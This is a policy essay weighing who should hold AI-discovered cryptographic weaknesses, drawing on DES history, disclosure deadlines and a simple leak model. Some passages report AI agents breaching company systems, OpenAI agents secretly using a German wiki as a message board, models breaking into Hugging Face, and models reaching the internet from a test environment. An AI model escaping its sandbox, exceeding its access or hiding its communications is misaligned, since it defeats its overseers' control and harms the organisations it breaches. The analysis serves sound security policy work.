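Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings voluntarily, as far as the public record shows. According to the Reuters sources, the NSA has since shown AI companies proposals that would:

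- require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work;
- limit the ability of commercial AI users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms;
- give the NSA a first look at any significant findings from AI code-breaking research.

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled exports of cryptography. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' questions.

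The companies have already moved toward the second proposal. They said in their joint statement that they were adding safeguards to their models, including those they use internally, to stop them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards would hinder criminals, but also the security researchers who test encryption by attacking it. Anthropic and OpenAI defended that kind of testing in the same statement, writing that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

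In a podcast released on December 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said encryption was a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. He said the government had correctly decided that it should determine who sees what, and when. There is a good democratic argument for this view, because code-breaking affects soldiers, diplomats and everyone with a bank account, and voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

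The argument is weaker when voters cannot see the decision. If Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cryptographic discoveries, it would have to debate who receives them and what the recipients may do with them. The NSA can get much the same result by asking. A company that depends on government contracts, or fears export controls like those that took Anthropic's models off the market in June, may find it hard to refuse. Altman also has more reason than most to agree, since OpenAI needs the government's goodwill.

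A clearance requirement would raise a legal problem, because officials generally cannot classify a company's own discovery. Reuters noted that the government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive work for it, but rarely uses them to restrict theoretical science. The small team that the NSA reportedly requested might avoid this problem. If a company's researchers worked under a contract with the agency, officials could probably claim control over the results and classify them.

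Foreign researchers would lose the most. One source told Reuters that the government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers in a way that barred them from reading it. AI companies employ experts from around the world, and would have to obtain exemptions for them or give the most important research to American staff. Some of those experts might go home and continue the same work for someone else, which the NSA does not want.

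The government has tried both kinds of control before. In the early 1980s, after the NSA complained that academic papers on cryptography could damage national security, a group set up by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing them. Some did. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Someone passed the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

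In the 1990s, US officials used export rules to restrict strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish a program, and a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules violated his freedom of speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule again. The NSA would probably face similar lawsuits if it tried to stop researchers from publishing mathematics, but such lawsuits are less likely when companies agree to stay silent.

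A company that loses two months of research after telling the government about a weakness also has less reason to report the next one. Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the loss, and presumably expected the government to take an interest. A smaller developer might decide not to test its models for cryptographic ability at all, and the government would then learn nothing from it.

### A code-breaking agency as the recipient

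The NSA is the natural agency to tell about a cryptographic weakness, because it employs some of the world's best code-breakers and can judge how serious the weakness is. It is also the agency most able to benefit from keeping the weakness secret, since it could exploit it without its targets noticing.

So far the NSA has acted more like a defender. It told the operators of American networks to move quickly, and VandeHei reported that it did so earlier than the three companies had expected, which pleased them all. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, told Newsweek that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". An agency that cared only about spying would have had little reason to reveal that some of the world's encryption was weak.

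The warning does little to reduce the NSA's ability to spy, however. Messages it has already stored are as readable as before. Foreign governments can read the notice too, but they do not know which of their systems to fix first, and many will take years to replace them. By withholding the details, the agency can protect the networks it advises directly and still keep much of its advantage over everyone else. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used the AI findings in this way, and it may simply want to avoid helping criminals. Outsiders cannot tell which motive explains its silence, because withholding the details serves both.

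The NSA's history makes some cryptographers suspicious. In 2006, NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for encryption that the NSA had promoted. Researchers pointed out the next year that whoever had chosen certain numbers in the design could have kept a secret key to it. After documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion, NIST told people to stop using the method and withdrew it in 2014. The episode also damaged the reputation of NIST, which was supposed to be the independent civilian partner.

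A right to a first look would make this conflict more serious. By their own account, Anthropic and OpenAI know what they found and helped decide when to tell the public. If the NSA received each finding first and could classify it, the agency would control how long the public waited for a warning. The government's process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws might not help, because it is unclear whether it covers weaknesses in mathematics as well as those in particular products. Officials have not said whether the board that runs the process considered the 2026 findings.

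### The DES dispute

The closest precedent began in the 1970s, when the NSA and IBM knew how to attack ciphers with a method that academics did not publish until 1990. In 1973, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) invited proposals for a cipher that businesses and civilian agencies could use. IBM submitted a design, and the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it. The result became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

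Outside cryptographers worried about the length of the DES key and the secrecy around part of the design. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. In 1977, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University calculated that a machine costing about $20 million could try them all in roughly a day. DES also scrambles data with eight small tables, called S-boxes, and neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how the designers had chosen the numbers in them. Critics feared that the NSA had hidden a weakness there that only it could use.

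The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated with access to secret evidence. In 1978 it published a short unclassified summary, which concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design. The agency had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough and had indirectly helped with the tables. Critics could not see the evidence, so many remained suspicious.

In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published a method called differential cryptanalysis that answered the question about the tables. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. If some differences are more common than others, the pattern gradually reveals the key. The method easily defeated several other ciphers but worked badly against DES. Their best attack on the full cipher, published soon afterwards, needed about 140 trillion chosen messages.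 When they replaced the tables with random ones, DES became much weaker.

Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained why in the IBM Journal of Research and Development in 1994. The designers had known about the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their reasons secret, because explaining them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries.

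Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret did not harm users of DES, because the designers had protected the cipher against it before anyone adopted DES. Potential attackers also went about 16 more years without the method, unless they found it themselves. The secrecy benefited American intelligence, but it harmed users of other ciphers. In 1987, the Japanese telephone company NTT introduced a fast cipher called FEAL, whose designers evidently did not know about differential cryptanalysis. Academics broke the early versions within a few years. Until then, anyone who relied on FEAL was exposed to the NSA and to any other agency that had discovered the method.

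According to the NSA's declassified history, the agency wanted a 48-bit key, IBM wanted 64 bits, and they compromised on 56. The NSA therefore strengthened DES against an attack that few people knew about, but made it easier to break by trying every key on a large enough computer. Diffie and Hellman were right about this danger because they could work it out from public information. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. Other critics suspected a trapdoor in the tables. They were apparently wrong, but the evidence that would have corrected them was secret.

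A British case from the same period shows that secret mathematics does not always stay secret for so long. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, worked out the principles of public-key encryption between 1970 and 1974. Academics in the United States published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, and the British government did not acknowledge its researchers' work until 1997.

The history of DES only partly supports keeping the 2026 findings secret. The NSA and IBM could repair DES quietly because it was still being designed. The encryption methods that AI has weakened are already in products all over the world, and the owners of those products have to make the repairs themselves. The DES secret also lasted because few people outside governments studied ciphers in 1974, whereas many laboratories now have models that can do advanced mathematics.

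## Whether other holders or safeguards would do better

A company that reports a sensitive finding to the government keeps its own copy, so reporting increases the number of holders. The company could instead tell nobody, share the finding with other AI companies, give it to an independent institute or several governments, or publish it. The choice depends partly on how well the company can guard a secret by itself.

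### Break-ins at AI companies

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Four former DOGE staff members had founded Cathedral months earlier, and it was working under an Anthropic program that lets outsiders test its systems and report what they find. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through ordinary sales, personnel and IT software from other companies. They reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages in which employees discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic said the agents did not reach its model weights, its source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

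A Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access that day and told federal officials. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. It sells security tools to the government, however, so it had a commercial reason to make the result sound alarming. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

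The result is more reassuring about model weights than about findings. Weights are enormous files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, but a description of a mathematical weakness can fit in a chat message. There is no public evidence that the Slack messages mentioned the encryption weaknesses, which Anthropic had reportedly begun disclosing to officials months earlier.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers a similar type of secret, techniques for improving AI systems. It identifies 44 ways to steal them, including through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It mainly recommends compartmentalizing them, so that few people know a whole technique and few computers contain one.

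A month before the Cathedral test, three researchers at a small Indian firm called Hacktron broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that they combined two flaws to reach employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository. They spent less than $3,000 on AI, far less than a hostile group could afford, and received a $6,500 reward.

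Companies can be as slow as agencies to admit failures. After a hacker got into an OpenAI staff forum in 2023, the company told its employees and board but not the public (Woollacott, *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*). In 2026, it stayed quiet for weeks about AI agents that had used a German wiki as a message board (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI also missed several warnings, including an alert on June 27, before its models broke into Hugging Face (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

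The security newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at about level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. Defenses at that level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the most capable states. A company might need isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting and limits on travel to reach levels 4 and 5 on RAND's newer scale for techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought it might need government help to get there.

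Officials can help a company protect a finding without reading it, for example by vetting employees or supplying a secure room. This would let the company keep the finding from China without also giving it to the NSA. But officials who control the vetting can influence whom the company employs.

### A simple model of leaks

Suppose each holder has a 2 percent chance of losing the finding in any year, and that each holder's luck is independent of the others'. The figure is only illustrative, since nobody knows the real rate and some holders never notice a theft. With *n* holders keeping the secret for *t* years, the chance that at least one of them loses it is

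1 − 0.98^(*n* × *t*)

| Holders | Years the finding stays secret | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10% |
| 2 | 5 | 18% |
| 4 | 5 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 8% |

When a company tells one agency about a flaw, the chance of a leak over five years rises from 10 to 18 percent. Four holders who must keep a secret for one year are slightly less likely to leak it than one holder who must keep it for five, so fixing a flaw quickly can matter more than limiting who knows about it. The EU's platform can send a report about a popular product to 27 national teams. If each team held the report for five years, the chance of a leak would be about 93 percent, which is one reason the EU lets a team withhold a report.

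One careless holder can add more risk than all the others combined. If three holders each had a 1 percent yearly risk of a leak and a fourth had a 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one leak over five years would be 49 percent, mostly because of the fourth.

Different holders' failures are not fully independent, because attackers who find a flaw in software that several holders use may steal from all of them at once. If four equal holders always failed together, they would be no more likely than one to lose the finding, so the actual risk for four is probably between 10 and 33 percent.

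Extra holders also matter less when others are likely to find the same thing. With a 20 percent yearly chance of rediscovery, the secret has about a 70 percent chance of getting out within five years with one holder and 78 percent with four. Without rediscovery, the gap would be 23 percentage points instead of 8.

The model makes a single holder look best, but it leaves out what holders do with the finding while it is still secret. With only one holder, nobody else can correct its mistakes or object if it turns the finding into a weapon. If each holder has a 50 percent chance of noticing a serious error in an official assessment, one holder would miss it half the time, while four independent holders would all miss it about 6 percent of the time. These figures are as arbitrary as the 2 percent. A leaked attack and an uncorrected mistake also do different kinds of harm, so there is no simple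 way to subtract one from the other.

More holders help only if they are competent and free to speak. The cryptographers who reportedly promised to keep the 2026 findings secret cannot warn the public if officials are wrong. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, objects that restricted access leaves people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say over the consequences. Sharing the findings with another spy agency would barely increase their influence.

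### An industry group, an institute, several governments or everyone

AI companies have an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and worrying capabilities. Competitors understand each other's findings well and may be able to add safeguards to their own models quickly. But a company may not want rivals to know what its next model can do, and competition law limits what companies can agree on. Small and open-source developers are mostly outside the group.

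Microsoft's program for warning security companies about upcoming fixes shows how such sharing can fail. In 2012, sample attack code for a serious Windows flaw appeared online within days of the fix. Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. The leak in effect came from the weakest holder, and expelling the company could not recover the code.

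An independent institute would have no weapons program and no product to sell, but it might not be able to keep its findings from the government. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute coordinates reports of software flaws through its CERT/CC center. In 2014, researchers at the institute, using Defense Department money, found a way to identify people using Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. A court order revealed in 2016 that the FBI had obtained information from that research with a subpoena. An institute that holds a sensitive AI finding could receive a similar demand and might have to keep the demand secret.

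Outside testers also give attackers new targets. In April 2026 an online group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, then open only to selected organizations, by using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating and had no sign that the access went beyond the contractor. That summer, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet from, or while using, the test environment of Irregular, an outside partner. Models that can escape a test may cause trouble for any institute, even one with honest staff.

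For sharing between governments, the most detailed proposal comes from Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, which deals with the British and American AI institutes and an international network of similar bodies. Thurnherr would ask whether the information belongs to a company, and whether a leak would help others build stronger AI or endanger security. The answers sort it into three groups:

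- information to share by default, such as testing standards, software for running tests and lessons about how to run an institute;
- information to consider case by case, such as detailed test methods, forecasts of what models will be able to do, and the results of tests on models already released;
- information to keep out of the network for now, such as results for unreleased models and reports of break-ins at AI companies, though an institute might share it with a trusted ally.

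Almost every sensitive finding would fall into the last two groups, so the scheme would do little to spread custody. Officials would also decide the middle cases according to their own country's priorities, and new officials could change those priorities. Thurnherr acknowledged that the categories were too broad and would need frequent revision.

The scheme is more useful for sharing the means to check a finding. If a British institute has the same test as CAISI, it can run the test on a released model and compare its result without either body sending the other a secret. But detailed methods for drawing out dangerous behavior are risky to share because a thief could use them too. Thurnherr also warned against a "monoculture" in which every institute relies on the same research. Two institutes with the same faulty test would confirm each other's mistakes.

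Publishing a finding removes any chance that it will be stolen or that one agency will secretly use the weakness, and it lets everyone check the evidence. This worked well for the attack on HAWK, a scheme nobody was using, but publishing an attack on encryption in current use could cause harm the same day.

In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to omit details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Officials considered giving the full details only to scientists who needed them, but nobody could set up a workable system quickly. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in full that year. A system for sharing sensitive AI findings with selected experts would need to be in place before anyone makes such a finding.

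No alternative holder clearly does better than a government on all four risks. Safeguards can reduce some of the risks for any holder, but their record is mixed.

### Testing at the company

Officials could test a model on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions. Britain tried this with telecom equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. From 2010 Huawei paid for a center in Banbury where staff with British security clearances examined the company's source code. A board led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre oversaw the work and published yearly reports.

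In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks of Huawei's equipment, and in 2019 it reported that the center had told British phone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. But the center's staff had trouble confirming that British networks were running the code they had read. AI testers would face the same difficulty if a company changed its model between testing and release.

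Letting officials examine findings at the company without keeping a copy reduces the risk of theft from the government and makes military use harder. A new administration would inherit only the conclusions. However, mistakes can be harder to catch if the company chooses what testers see, as OpenAI did for METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face break-in. The NSA might also refuse to bring its classified benchmark into a private building. This safeguard works poorly for encryption weaknesses, since even the name of a weak method is worth stealing.

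### Deletion dates

An agreement can require an agency to destroy a finding after a set time. In the illustrative model, a company and an agency that both keep a finding for five years have an 18 percent chance of losing it. If the agency deletes its copy after one year, the chance falls to 11 percent.

Under a 2012 law, British police carried out such a deletion, removing more than 1.7 million DNA profiles of children and of people who had not been convicted. The NSA has a poorer record. In 2015 the court that oversees its surveillance criticized it for keeping some records that the agency's own rules required it to delete. In 2018 the agency did delete all the phone records it had collected since 2015 under one program, after finding that it had no legal right to some of them and could not separate those from the rest.

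Deleting a finding on a set date leaves less for a thief to take or a new administration to reuse, but an agency can still use the finding before then. Deletion also destroys evidence that a later investigation might need, though a sealed record of who saw the finding and what they decided would preserve some of it. Deletion works best for a bulky test result and badly for a short proof, which an analyst can remember.

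### Enforceable use limits

The US census has one of the strictest limits on data use in American law. The Census Bureau may use people's answers only for statistics, and an employee who reveals them can face five years in prison and a large fine. In 1980, FBI agents arrived at a census office in Colorado Springs with a search warrant, and a census worker held them off until senior officials settled the matter without giving up confidential answers.

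Census confidentiality failed as a safeguard when Congress suspended it during the Second World War. In 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Historians did not prove this until 2007.

A law limiting how the government may use AI findings would directly reduce the risks of changed priorities and military use, and a president could not revoke it alone, as Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. It would not prevent theft or stop officials from misreading findings they use for a permitted purpose. Violations would also be harder to notice than misuse of census answers, which come from millions of people, some of whom can sue. Access logs that an outside auditor can inspect would help enforce the limit.

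### A civilian recipient

In 1987 Congress gave NIST, rather than the NSA, responsibility for the security of most civilian government computers. Two years later NIST signed an agreement that set up a joint working group with the NSA, and in 1991 it proposed a digital signature standard that the NSA had designed. Despite the law, NIST still depended on the NSA for expertise. The same relationship produced Dual_EC_DRBG, the withdrawn random number method.

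Aviation has a more successful example. Pilots did not trust a reporting program run by the Federal Aviation Administration, because the agency could also punish them. NASA, which has no such power, took over in 1976. It has received well over a million reports, and it removes identifying details before passing them on. NASA also has its own aviation experts, so it can analyze the reports without the regulator's help.

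Keeping findings in a civilian office such as CAISI, separate from the spy agencies, reduces the risk that they become intelligence tools and may encourage companies to report. It may also increase the risk of theft, since a civilian office is likely to have weaker protection than the NSA's classified networks. CAISI would need a law saying what it may pass to spy agencies. It would also need its own cryptographers, who would be hard to fund on $10 million a year.

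### Cleared reviewers, boards and dissent

JASON is a group of outside scientists, many with security clearances, that has advised the US government since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed secret research on how plutonium ages inside nuclear weapons. Officials had estimated that the plutonium cores would last at least 45 years, but JASON concluded in a public summary that most types would last at least 100 years. That weakened the case for quickly building a large factory to make replacements, and officials did not have to publish the underlying data.

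JASON depends on the agencies that hire it. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut ties after JASON refused to accept new members DARPA had chosen. In 2019 the Pentagon let JASON's main contract lapse, and the National Nuclear Security Administration kept the group going with its own contract.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body whose members can see classified material, had a similar success. In 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the program the next year. But in January 2025 Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving it with too few to start new official work.

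Reviewers like these mainly reduce the risk of unchecked error. For example, a panel of cryptographers could have examined the 2026 encryption weaknesses and told the public whether "no immediate and widespread threat" was a fair description. But reviewers also add a few people who could leak the finding, and they cannot stop an agency from using it or changing its priorities.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a different situation, in which the US government takes direct control of building AI that matches human abilities. It takes no position on whether that should happen. Its seven safety features include a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to block key decisions, an internal audit team, and a separate team to estimate risks. Technical staff could also object anonymously through a formal channel, with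 someone else representing them. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted this channel to resolve disagreements, not just record them.

The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, shows the limits of an internal safeguard. In July 2021 about two dozen diplomats at the Kabul embassy used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse, as it did the next month. The department had to reply but did not have to change its plans. Members of Congress saw the message only in 2023, after a committee chairman threatened to hold the secretary of state in contempt.

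A board with binding powers would help more than a channel for raising concerns, but a president might ignore it or replace its members. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal auditors of federal agencies, without the notice to Congress that the law requires. A judge later found he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. These safeguards can also keep disagreement inside the government, as happened with the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq.

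### Publication deadlines

Software researchers have addressed a related problem by setting deadlines for disclosure. CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after telling the software's maker, whether or not there is a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they meet that deadline, it usually waits another 30 days so users can install the fix. By 2019 Google reported that makers had met the deadline, including a short grace period, for more than 95 percent of the flaws the team had found.

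Sometimes a fixed publication date does harm. In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Publication is also more dangerous now than in 2015. The Deep View, a newsletter, cited an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers now target 88 percent of known flaws within two days of publication. The figure probably covers only flaws that attackers exploit at all, since they ignore most of them, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. Even so, a user who waits a month to install a fix takes a larger risk than they used to.

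A disclosure deadline reduces three of the four risks. It limits how long an agency can exploit a weakness, gives outsiders the evidence to check official claims, and makes a stolen copy lose value sooner. It also protects against a change of priorities if someone outside the government controls the date. But anyone who has not fixed the weakness by that date becomes an easier target. A deadline does not suit a test result showing how a model could help someone make a pathogen, since there may be no fix to wait for.

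Replacing encryption takes longer than 90 days, but a 2017 case shows that a longer schedule can work. Researchers found that a widely used code library from the chipmaker Infineon produced weak encryption keys. They told the company in February and agreed to wait eight months. In October they announced which products the flaw affected, and about two weeks later they published the full method. Estonia, whose national identity cards used the affected chips, had been preparing since late August. In early November it suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 cards until their owners updated them.

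Naming the affected method before publishing the attack gives people time to choose what to replace, but others may work out the attack in the meantime. In July 2008, software makers released fixes for a flaw in the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. Dan Kaminsky, who had discovered the flaw, asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for a month. Someone worked them out in 13 days, and AI models would probably be faster.

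A schedule for the 2026 weaknesses would therefore need two dates, one for naming the methods and a much later one for explaining the attacks, both set before officials become reluctant to give up the secret. If the NSA could postpone either date by itself, the schedule would add little to the yearly review that the government already applies to the software flaws it keeps secret. Vendors take Project Zero's deadline seriously because Google can publish without their permission.
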